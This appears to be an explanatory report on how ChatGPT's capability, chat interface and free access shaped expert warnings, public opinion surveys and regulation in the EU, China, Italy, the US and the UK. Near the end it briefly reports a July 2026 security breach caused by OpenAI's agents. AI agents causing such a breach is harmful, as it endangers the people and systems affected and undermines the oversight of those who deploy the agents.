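The first of these reasons is about capability, and the evidence for it came from GPT-4. The second is about the conduct of rival firms, which ChatGPT's adoption had changed. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 into a calm market, the same people might have been worried, but they would have had less reason to demand an immediate pause. The letter did not mention Bing's strange behaviour, which would have been an obvious example of poor control.

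The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement cited no system or study. Its organisers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many people shared it. The statement is therefore weak evidence of which release changed the signatories' minds. Some of them had held the same view for years, and the attention that followed ChatGPT may have made it easier to say so in public.

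### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers before and after these releases. It published the first results as *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the second survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In both surveys, the group asked when there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could fully take over every occupation.

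| | Summer 2022 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | June to August 2022 | October 2023 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | About 17% | About 15% |
| Researchers invited | Authors at two leading conferences | Authors at six leading conferences and journals |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
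| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

The forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years closer in just over a year. Between 2016 and 2022, it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though researchers had seen GPT-3 and its successors by then. Something between the two later surveys clearly affected the field more than the release of language models through the API.

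The surveys don't show what shortened the forecasts, because too much changed between them. A researcher might have shortened a forecast because GPT-4 could do more than expected, or because ChatGPT's popularity meant far more money would go into the next models. Grace and colleagues also invited authors from more conferences and journals than before, which may have changed the mix of respondents.

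The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet in 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. The wording therefore affected the forecasts more than all the events between the two surveys did. The direction of the change is easier to trust than either date, because both forecasts moved earlier.

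The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The typical researcher came to expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous. Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds about both the timing and the danger, were not typical of the field.

### What capability could do without open access

Expert opinion followed GPT-4's capability more closely than any other outcome did. Experts can learn that a model does something new from a demonstration or a technical report alone, as Gates did before ChatGPT existed. Press attention could also grow while access was restricted, because one columnist's conversation reached millions of readers. Public sentiment may have moved too, but the Weibo data can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of other news.

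Total use of ChatGPT did not visibly change in response to GPT-4. People without access to the model couldn't adopt it, and most of those who could have paid for it already had a free chatbot that was good enough for a poem or an email. If OpenAI had launched its first chatbot behind the same paywall, the effect on adoption could have been quite different.

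## What surveys and experiments say about public attitudes

People could form an opinion of ChatGPT by using it or by hearing about it. An ordinary survey can't show which shaped their views, because people who expect to like a product are more likely to try it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided this problem in *Rage Against the Machine?* by choosing at random who would use ChatGPT.

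### An experiment on using ChatGPT

In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues used the polling company YouGov to recruit 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. Participants had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated text. The best 10% in each group earned a bonus. Afterwards both groups answered the same questions about AI, their jobs and politics.

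Haslberger and colleagues found that using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid of losing their jobs or more negative about AI, although they had predicted both. People who used it were no more likely to expect to lose their job to technology, or to someone better at using it. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that people like them would benefit from AI and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

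Both groups had lived through the same Bing incidents, expert warnings and months of publicity, so these can't explain the difference between them. The experiment therefore separates the effect of personal use from that of viral adoption, but it can't separate capability from interface, because everyone who used ChatGPT got the model and the chat window together.

Using ChatGPT also made people more supportive of government help for workers, especially training, and they placed themselves further left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think people expected to gain from AI themselves but worried that others would lose out. Their analysis of written answers only partly supports this. In describing what mattered most about AI and the labour market, participants who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and retraining and slightly more about what AI could not do, so using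 it may have reassured them partly by showing them its limits.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the control group had ChatGPT accounts too. YouGov could not embed ChatGPT in the survey at the time, so the researchers needed people who already had access. About 30% of participants used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it despite having an account. For most participants, the experiment therefore measured the effect of one more session, while the people who reacted to ChatGPT in December 2022 had never seen anything like it.

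Haslberger and colleagues expect that first contact would have a larger effect, because complete beginners would be more impressed. Their results changed little when they excluded frequent users, which suggests that familiarity did not matter much within this group. But people without an account may differ in other ways. Some had probably avoided ChatGPT because they disliked the idea of it, and a first session could have won them over or confirmed their dislike.

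The tasks also suited ChatGPT, and participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. Someone who had asked for legal references and received invented ones might have answered differently, and a good impression can fade within weeks. The effect may also have differed between groups. Using ChatGPT raised the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks by about 10 points among men and about 1 point among women, but the sample was too small to show that this gap was real.

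### How people heard about ChatGPT

Far more people heard about ChatGPT in its first two months than used it. YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023) asked 1,000 American adults about it between 24 and 27 January, before the new Bing was released. About 47% had heard at least a little about ChatGPT. Of those, 12% had used it, or roughly 6% of all adults, while another 38%, about three times as many, had only seen text it had written for someone else.

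In the same survey, 36% of Americans said advances in AI text generation would be bad for society, 13% said they would be good, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The oldest respondents were the most negative, although they knew the least about ChatGPT. Among people aged 65 and over, 48% thought AI text generation would be bad and 68% had heard nothing about ChatGPT, compared with 27% and 43% of adults under 30. Many people were evidently judging the general idea of machines that write rather than ChatGPT itself.

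Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, followed a panel of Dutch adults through 2023 to find out what part the news played in any *moral panic*, a period of intense and mostly negative public concern that exaggerates a threat. Sociologists have often blamed the press for such panics but have rarely measured its influence on the audience.

Dubèl and colleagues used *linkage analysis*, which combines a survey with a count of what newspapers published. They collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and asked the panel how many days a week they read each of 17 print and online outlets. For each outlet, they multiplied a person's weekly reading days by the number of ChatGPT articles it published in the four weeks before the survey. They added up these products for each person and took the logarithm, so that a few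 very heavy readers would not dominate.

Suppose someone reads a newspaper seven days a week and a news website twice a week. If the newspaper published 10 articles about ChatGPT and the website 20, the person's exposure is 7 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 110, which has a logarithm of 4.7. The average in the panel was about 4.

Among people who had not heard of ChatGPT, those with more exposure were more likely to learn of it by the next survey. The model predicts that 54% of people with exposure one standard deviation above the average would do so, compared with 45% of people one standard deviation below.

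The tone of the coverage seemed to matter much less. Dubèl and colleagues used a language model to label each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and included those labels in the exposure score. People whose newspapers were more negative about ChatGPT did not expect it to have a significantly worse effect on society, nor did people whose newspapers used stronger terms expect a larger one.

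This is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave randomly chosen people articles about ChatGPT, because here people chose what they read. Someone who reads three newspapers a day is probably also more likely to hear about ChatGPT from colleagues, so some of the apparent effect of newspapers would come from those conversations. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for age, education, digital skills, television news and social media use, but could not adjust for everything.

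The finding that tone had no effect is also uncertain. The exposure score treats daily readers as having seen every article, though many probably skipped most of them, and it relies on reading habits that people reported only once. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. The result also covers only newspapers and news websites, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a warning seen on television or in a screenshot from a friend.

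### A dip in the spring of 2023

The Dutch panel answered questions about ChatGPT four times in 2023. The researchers asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT how they expected it to affect society.

| | January–February | March–April | July–August | September–October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Expected size of its effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
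| Expected direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

The awareness figures are probably a little high. People who join an online panel tend to be comfortable with technology, and anyone who answered the first survey had read the name ChatGPT by the second. Dubèl and colleagues also removed people who first said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they had not.

Dubèl and colleagues found no moral panic and reported that views of ChatGPT became slightly more positive over time. But their model takes each person's previous answer into account, so the trend it measures can only start in March and April. The average ended the whole period where it began. In between, people came to expect a larger and worse effect on society, then partly returned to their earlier views.

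Some of the drop could have come from people who first heard of ChatGPT between the surveys, because 17% more of the panel had heard of it by the second one. But these newcomers alone probably don't explain it. If everyone who knew about ChatGPT in the first survey had kept the same opinion, the newcomers would have needed to average about 2.5 on the last scale to bring the figure down to 3.32. They would also have needed to average about 6.3 on the scale for size. Such strong opinions seem unlikely among people who had only just heard of the product.

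Many people who already knew ChatGPT therefore seem to have become more worried between the first two surveys. The new Bing, GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause all came out around then, but the panel can't show which of them contributed to the worry. It had largely gone by the summer.

### Surveys from before and after the launch

Other surveys put the same questions to one group of people before ChatGPT's launch and to a different group in 2023. They measure the combined effect of everything that happened in between.

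In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked people in Switzerland whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, such as who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which prisoners to release. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, asked Americans about AI's mental abilities, its dangers and how people should treat it. Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the university's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) summarises their results.

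| Survey | Before | After | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | January–February 2022, 1,514 people | July–August 2023, 1,488 people | AI decisions "not acceptable at all": 23.9% to 30.1%. Only humans should decide: 18.0% to 25.5% |
| Anthis and colleagues | November–December 2021, 1,232 people | April–May 2023, 1,169 people | AI may harm "me personally": 50.7% to 58.7%. AI may harm people in the USA: 64.5% to 70.4% |
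| Jones and Skiena | March 2021, nearly 500 people | April 2023, nearly 500 people | AGI seems more achievable, more opposition to giving it human rights, no significant change on whether to build it |

All three surveys found some movement towards caution, but none included questions about ChatGPT in particular. Baumann and colleagues told respondents that "artificial intelligence" meant software such as voice assistants, self-driving cars, product recommendations and facial recognition, and did not list chatbots that write text. Someone could enjoy using ChatGPT for emails and still oppose letting any computer decide who leaves prison.

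Baumann and colleagues raise the possibility that ChatGPT nevertheless changed these answers by changing what people imagined when they read the word "AI". They also suggest that news about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical, but they don't claim to have shown what caused the change.

In Switzerland, people with university degrees kept roughly the same opinions, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance of AI fell significantly for five of the seven kinds of decision, and men's fell significantly only for loans. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT. If using it had made people more critical, opinions should have changed most among the people most likely to use it. But ChatGPT's early users were mostly men, and in the Dutch panel highly educated people were more likely to learn about it.

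Anthis and colleagues found that Americans saw AI as more capable and more dangerous in 2023. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of AI's ability to think analytically rose from 62.7 to 67.1, and the average for experiencing emotions rose from 34.3 to 36.8. This fits the idea that ChatGPT showed people what AI could do and that this alarmed some of them.

But when Anthis and colleagues asked another sample of Americans about large language models, the average rating for analytical thinking was only 57.7. People may have had robots or science fiction in mind when they rated AI in general. The period between the surveys also included June 2022, when a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, so some of the change could have happened before ChatGPT existed.

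Opinions about policy moved less. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of questions in the survey. This correction is necessary because, among dozens of questions, a few will seem to show a change by chance.

The Stony Brook survey is the weakest of the three because the researchers had to change how they recruited respondents. They used a Google survey service in 2021, but Google closed it, so they recruited the second sample through Prolific, an online platform. People on Prolific may know more about technology than the earlier respondents did, which could explain why they thought AGI was more achievable. Anthis and colleagues, who kept the same recruitment method, found no significant change in support for giving sentient AI legal rights. The surveys asked about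 different rights for different kinds of machine, but the contrast is another reason not to put much weight on the Stony Brook result.

### Differences between polls

Polls that asked similar questions may not reliably fill the gap between 2022 and mid-2023. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, compared its results with those of two earlier polls, and found differences too large to be changes of opinion.

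| Poll of American adults | Date | Wants government to regulate AI | Expects more good than harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris-MITRE | November 2022 | 82% | |
| Monmouth University | January 2023 | 55% | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 70% | 48% |

If these polls were read as a series, support for regulation would have fallen by 27 points in the two months around ChatGPT's launch and then recovered by 15. Optimism about AI would have grown fivefold during the three months that included Bing's hostile conversations and the pause letter.

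The wording is a better explanation. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between "good" and "harm", so fewer people chose the middle. On regulation, Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked about a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, while the Harris-MITRE figure was for government regulation of AI.

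Surveys get especially high numbers when they ask people whether they agree with a statement. In a further survey by Anthis and colleagues in mid-2023, 47.9% of Americans agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people agreed with both statements. When Rethink Priorities instead gave people a range of probabilities and a time limit, only 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. It also found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

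Reactions to ChatGPT are therefore easier to measure with identical questions. Besides producing false positives, a survey that was in progress on 30 November 2022 could miss even a strong effect on the people who had heard of ChatGPT, because in the first weeks most people had not. If, to use invented numbers, 10% of the public had heard of it by mid-December and hearing of it made them 10 points more negative, the national average would move by only 1 point, well within the 3.7-point margin of error in YouGov's survey of 1,000 people.

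### What could have made people more cautious

Using ChatGPT made people more favourable to AI in the British experiment, but the Swiss and American surveys found that the public had become more wary. Personal use is therefore unlikely to have caused this wariness and may even have limited it. If everyone in Switzerland who had tried ChatGPT had become 7 points less likely to see AI as a threat, the national figure would have fallen by about 3 points, and other causes would have had to more than offset that fall.

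This argument combines different countries and different questions. The experiment measured general opinions of AI after a successful session, while the Swiss survey covered decisions that affect people's lives. ChatGPT could have made people more positive about AI as a tool but, because it made obvious mistakes, more reluctant to let AI diagnose patients. The argument also depends on first contact and later use changing opinions in the same direction, which the experiment did not test.

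Some of the change may have begun before ChatGPT. Each survey in the table has only one measurement from before the launch, so a decline that started in early 2022 would look the same as one that started in December. A third survey from the autumn of 2022 would have helped tell them apart.

Changes in who answered could plausibly explain the Stony Brook results but not the others. Baumann et al. and Anthis et al. each recruited people the same way each time and weighted the answers to match the population. In Switzerland, the share of people who dropped out or failed the attention check also changed little between the two surveys.

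The Bing incidents and the experts' warnings fit the evidence better. They came before the second round of all three surveys, and the Dutch panel became more worried at about the same time. Haslberger and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in Spain by Gallego and colleagues, in which information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing technological change, whereas using ChatGPT reduced support for limits on AI. But a few weeks of alarming news probably can't explain everything, because the Dutch panel's worry had faded by the summer, when the Swiss were still more critical than they had been in 2022.

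Other people's use of ChatGPT could have had a more lasting effect. Without using it themselves, teachers could worry about students handing in essays it had written, and office workers could worry about what their managers might do with it. In YouGov's January survey, when very few Americans had used ChatGPT, 45% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and only 14% expected it to create more. Viral adoption may therefore have made the public more cautious, even though people who tried ChatGPT tended to like it. Testing this would require introducing ChatGPT to some towns or workplaces and not to others.

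## How governments responded

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. The first covered 524 officials in April and May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the second covered 504 in May and June 2023. By the second survey, Republicans had moved towards majority support for government regulation of AI, though Democrats still supported it more strongly and consistently.

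It is less clear whether officials' expectations about AI's effects changed. When the researchers replaced "don't know" responses with estimated answers, they found officials more pessimistic in 2023, so this result depends partly on the estimates. Officials feared more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but hoped for benefits in areas such as innovation and infrastructure. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

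With about 500 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 6 percentage points, and a larger one within a single party. ChatGPT is only one of several possible causes of any real change, as with the other surveys from mid-2023. The surveys also covered local officials, who don't write national AI laws.

The people who write government rules publish dated drafts and usually give reasons, which makes it easier to tell what a government was already planning from what it changed because of ChatGPT.

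### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk and have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none.

National governments recognized well before ChatGPT that a model that can write anything poses a problem because it has no single use. They negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, which member states take turns to chair. As chair, Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in November 2021. In May 2022 the governments discussed a French text with a new definition, which covered systems designed for tasks such as image and speech recognition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency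 defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) announced the governments' common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. But their ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November, so ChatGPT can't have influenced it.

Under that position, *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains, the rules for high-risk AI would not have applied directly to general-purpose systems. The EU would first have assessed the likely impact and then specified in a later act how the rules should apply.

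The European Parliament, which had not yet settled its own position, went further. In February 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed that the high-risk list include systems that write complex text without human oversight. GPT-4 was not out yet and Bing's chatbot had only just appeared, so ChatGPT is the most likely cause of the proposal. In mid-March, about a week before the pause letter, they drafted separate duties for general-purpose AI.

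The AI Act text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 covered "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database. If a model generated text or images, they would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train it. These duties would apply whether developers sold the model through an API, built it into a product or gave it away.

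Parliament therefore probably acted because ChatGPT was popular, but the rules it wrote covered the underlying model. Under its text, OpenAI would have had the same duties for GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT's release, when only developers used the model.

In an open letter in April 2023, Benifei, Tudorache and ten other members of Parliament wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter. They promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a world summit on the subject. The pause letter can't have prompted their work on such rules, because the February and March drafts came before it. Its warnings may have helped them win over colleagues, and politicians seeking support for a bill have good reason to cite well-known scientists.

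The final Act takes both capability and adoption into account. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they are stricter for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a rough measure of capability. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on other criteria, including its number of registered users.

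### China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT

Three Chinese authorities signed rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch. They had published a draft in January and were concerned mainly with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings of real people, but the rules also covered software that writes text or holds a dialogue. Companies had to verify their users' identities and label output that could mislead the public, including the output of chatbots that imitate people.

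Chinese authorities published rules for chatbots on 11 December 2022, before China had reacted to ChatGPT. The rules took effect on 10 January 2023.

On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules specifically for generative AI. The draft would make companies responsible for what their models produced and require them to use lawful training data. Companies would also have to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and the output would have to reflect "core socialist values".

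The draft did not mention ChatGPT, but its timing is hard to explain without ChatGPT. The existing rules were only three months old and already covered text, and regulators rarely replace or extend rules that soon. In the meantime, ChatGPT had become famous and Chinese companies had rushed to build their own versions. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March, and Alibaba presented a competitor on the day the draft came out.

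Chinese officials were also trying to keep ChatGPT itself out of the country. In February, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group, two of China's largest technology companies, not to offer access to it. A government could therefore respond to ChatGPT even if people in its country did not have free access to it.

The prospect of public access may have driven China's response. The final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, exempted organisations that developed generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. They required a security assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, after the authorities had approved it. China's government thus set rules before the public got access, while governments in the United States and Europe discussed rules after the public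 already had a chatbot.

If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT behind an API everywhere, Chinese companies would have had less reason to build consumer chatbots, and the regulator would have had less to regulate. Adoption in one country can therefore cause government action in another, partly by changing what local firms do. The Chinese case doesn't show that governments would have responded to the model alone. Both sets of Chinese rules remain in force.

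### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, according to its later decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

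Ten days after the bug, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had applied since 2018. IRIS Merlin reports that OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy in response. The Garante gave four grounds, most of which would also have applied to the earlier API models.

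| The Garante's ground | Would it apply to models behind the API? | Closest component |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data | Yes, for training data | None: it concerns how OpenAI built the model |
| No legal basis for training on personal data | Yes | None, for the same reason |
| False statements about real people | Yes | Capability, or rather its limits |
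| No age check, although the minimum age was 13 | Much less, because few children used it | Interface and free access |

OpenAI had trained models on personal data from the internet for years, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had not acted against its API. The difference with ChatGPT was the number of people involved. The Garante put ChatGPT's Italian users at 1.8 million in March 2023 and cited that figure in rating the violations very serious. It added that OpenAI might have collected information about almost anyone in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT.

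The bug explains why the Garante acted in March, but it was a small part of the case. It may have affected 440 Italian users, about one in 4,000 of those who used ChatGPT that month. When the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, only €320,000 was for failing to report the breach.

OpenAI argued that it had not planned to run a major consumer service and had improved its compliance once ChatGPT's user base grew. The Garante replied that companies must follow the GDPR however successful their products are. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's appeal, noted that the GDPR also applies whether or not users pay. OpenAI's legal duties therefore did not arise from free access or a large user base, but the large user base made the case more serious and a regulator far more likely to investigate.

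The Garante's conditions for lifting the block support this reading. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante asked for a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, an age check and an information campaign, among other measures. It did not ask OpenAI to weaken the model, charge for it or replace the chat window. ChatGPT returned at the end of April after OpenAI had met several of the conditions, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

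In early 2025 the Garante similarly restricted another chatbot, the Chinese system DeepSeek. The Garante (2026) noted that people had downloaded it millions of times within days.

The block also removed access for about four weeks while ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries, making it a rare test of the effect of access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks increased. Some people evidently valued ChatGPT enough to try to get around the block, though programmers are better at this than most users.

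Italy's loss of access to ChatGPT did not calm the political reaction. Within two weeks, the Canadian and Spanish privacy authorities had opened investigations, and Europe's data protection authorities had set up a joint task force. They were probably responding to Italy's action as well as to ChatGPT, since a regulator that stays silent after another has acted may look negligent.

The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine in March 2026 because responsibility for the case had passed to the Irish authority. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The judgment does not affect the evidence of why the Garante acted.

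### The United States

The American government was already working on AI policy before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles on issues such as discrimination and privacy. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had ordered two years earlier.

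ChatGPT had a direct effect in Congress within two months of its launch. On 26 January 2023, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, introduced a resolution calling on the House to pay attention to AI. ChatGPT had written the whole text from a short prompt. Lieu introduced it before the release of Bing's chatbot and GPT-4, and he relied on both a capable model and a chat window. He could probably have produced the text in the Playground a few months earlier, but it would have attracted much less attention because few of his colleagues would have known the system.

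The best-known hearing took place on 16 May, when Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, played a recording of a software clone of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

Blumenthal's comparison with social media is about adoption, because those companies became hard to regulate once billions of people used them. His recording demonstrated capability, though half of it came from software unrelated to ChatGPT. Altman talked mostly about future models. He suggested that the government license the development of models above a certain level of capability, which could have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors.

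Altman had also given about 60 House members a demonstration over dinner the evening before. It probably impressed some of them, but they had come to see the head of a company whose product was already famous. So many probably would not have come for the same demonstration in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, justifying it partly by how fast AI's capabilities were advancing. Among many other measures, the order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, even if the model had no users. That threshold was about five times what outsiders estimated had been used to train GPT-4.

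Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press a more personal explanation. He said Biden had been both impressed and alarmed after seeing fake AI images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry and a demonstration of voice cloning. Watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain gave Biden more to worry about, according to Reed.

Staff like to show that a president is personally engaged, and a film is a more memorable example than a memo, so it helps to compare an account like this with what the government did. The order told officials to develop guidance on labelling AI-generated content, which fits Biden's reaction to fake images and voices. The reporting threshold doesn't follow from any of these experiences, but it fits the warnings of researchers and the views of the AI companies, whose heads had met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House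 in May.

The account also mixes ChatGPT with other technologies. Image generators and voice cloning would have existed without it, and an election was a year away, so the president would probably have heard about deepfakes anyway. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The United Kingdom and the Bletchley summit

In the UK, official documents show a sharp change within ten weeks. The government had announced in July 2022 that it would leave AI to existing regulators. In its white paper of 29 March 2023, it kept this approach, planned no new AI law and added a discussion of large language models. By then ChatGPT had been out for four months, GPT-4 for two weeks and the pause letter for one week.

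On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety. The most important events before this seem to have been his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and the publication of the extinction statement six days later. Sunak responded publicly to the statement at the time and quoted it in a speech in October, a week before the summit.

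His account fits the dates better than most. ChatGPT's capability, interface and price changed little between March and May, so they can't explain why the government changed course in May rather than March. GPT-4 may have had a delayed effect, as ministers and officials learned what it could do.

Sunak had other motives he was less likely to stress. A summit gave Britain a leading role in a new field after it had left the EU, and Google DeepMind was based in London. Company heads may have overstated what their technology would soon do. The warnings were probably persuasive partly because they suited the government's plans.

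The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The institute that the UK set up to test such models is now called the AI Security Institute.

### Which acts needed ChatGPT

What a government regulates is poor evidence of what prompted it to act. ChatGPT's popularity drew most of these governments' attention to AI, but the European and American thresholds are based on computing power, and China's rules depend on whether the public can use a service.

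| Act | Already under way in November 2022? | Most likely cause of the change | Probable course without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules | Yes, signed | None | The same |
| EU AI Act, as a whole | Yes | Not applicable | Passed in some form |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, but mostly postponed | ChatGPT's adoption, then GPT-4 and the warnings | Later and weaker |
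| China's generative AI rules | Partly | ChatGPT's fame and the Chinese chatbots that followed | Later, perhaps as an amendment |
| Italy's order | No, but the law existed | Adoption, then the bug | No order in spring 2023 |
| Senate hearing with Altman | No | ChatGPT's adoption | A less prominent hearing, if any |
| US executive order | Partly | GPT-4, deepfakes and the warnings | Narrower, with less on powerful models |
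| Bletchley summit | No | The warnings and meetings with company heads | Probably none in 2023 |

The last column is the least certain, because OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4. If it had cancelled ChatGPT in November 2022, it might have released a free chatbot with the stronger model a few months later, and governments might have reacted similarly by the end of 2023. If GPT-4 had appeared only in the API, researchers would probably still have warned about it, but fewer ministers would have understood what the warnings were about. Italy's order would have been the least likely response, since it depended on many Italian users and a bug in a consumer product.

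The executive order and the summit are harder to judge. Their stated reasons concern capability, which a small group of experts and company heads could have explained to a government without any public excitement. But GPT-3's developers and critics had tried to interest politicians in such risks since 2020, and no president or prime minister had responded on this scale. In 2023 the experts had new capabilities to warn about, and ChatGPT's popularity probably made political leaders much more willing to listen.

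## Later releases that lacked one of the components

By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used a free chatbot, and companies were releasing strong models in ways that had no counterpart in 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave away a model close in capability to one that OpenAI charged for. OpenAI released GPT-5 to a public that already had ChatGPT. Anthropic withheld one model from the public and then sold a restricted version of its successor. In July 2026 a security breach by OpenAI's agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks on its own) caused a political reaction without a product launch.

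| Case | New capability for its audience | Chat interface | Free access | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Some | Yes | Yes | Release during the holidays |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Large for people who had not paid for o1 | Yes | Yes | Claims about cost, and the company's nationality |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Moderate | Yes, as before | Yes, as before | OpenAI removed older models the same day |
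| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Large | None for the public | No | Anthropic's own warnings |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Large, with some uses blocked | Yes | No | Officials had already opposed the release |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Shown, but not offered to anyone | No | No | Elections and other warnings that autumn |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Large | Yes | Not at first | The breach two months earlier |

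### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on certain benchmarks, according to a report on the site techyes. OpenAI had already been selling o1 to subscribers for months, but most of the public had never paid for it, so the capability was new to them.

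DeepSeek released both V3 and R1 with open weights, so anyone could download the models and run them on their own computers. People could also chat with either model for free. V3 is a useful comparison for R1 because the company, the price and the open weights were the same. V3 impressed specialists but drew little attention elsewhere.

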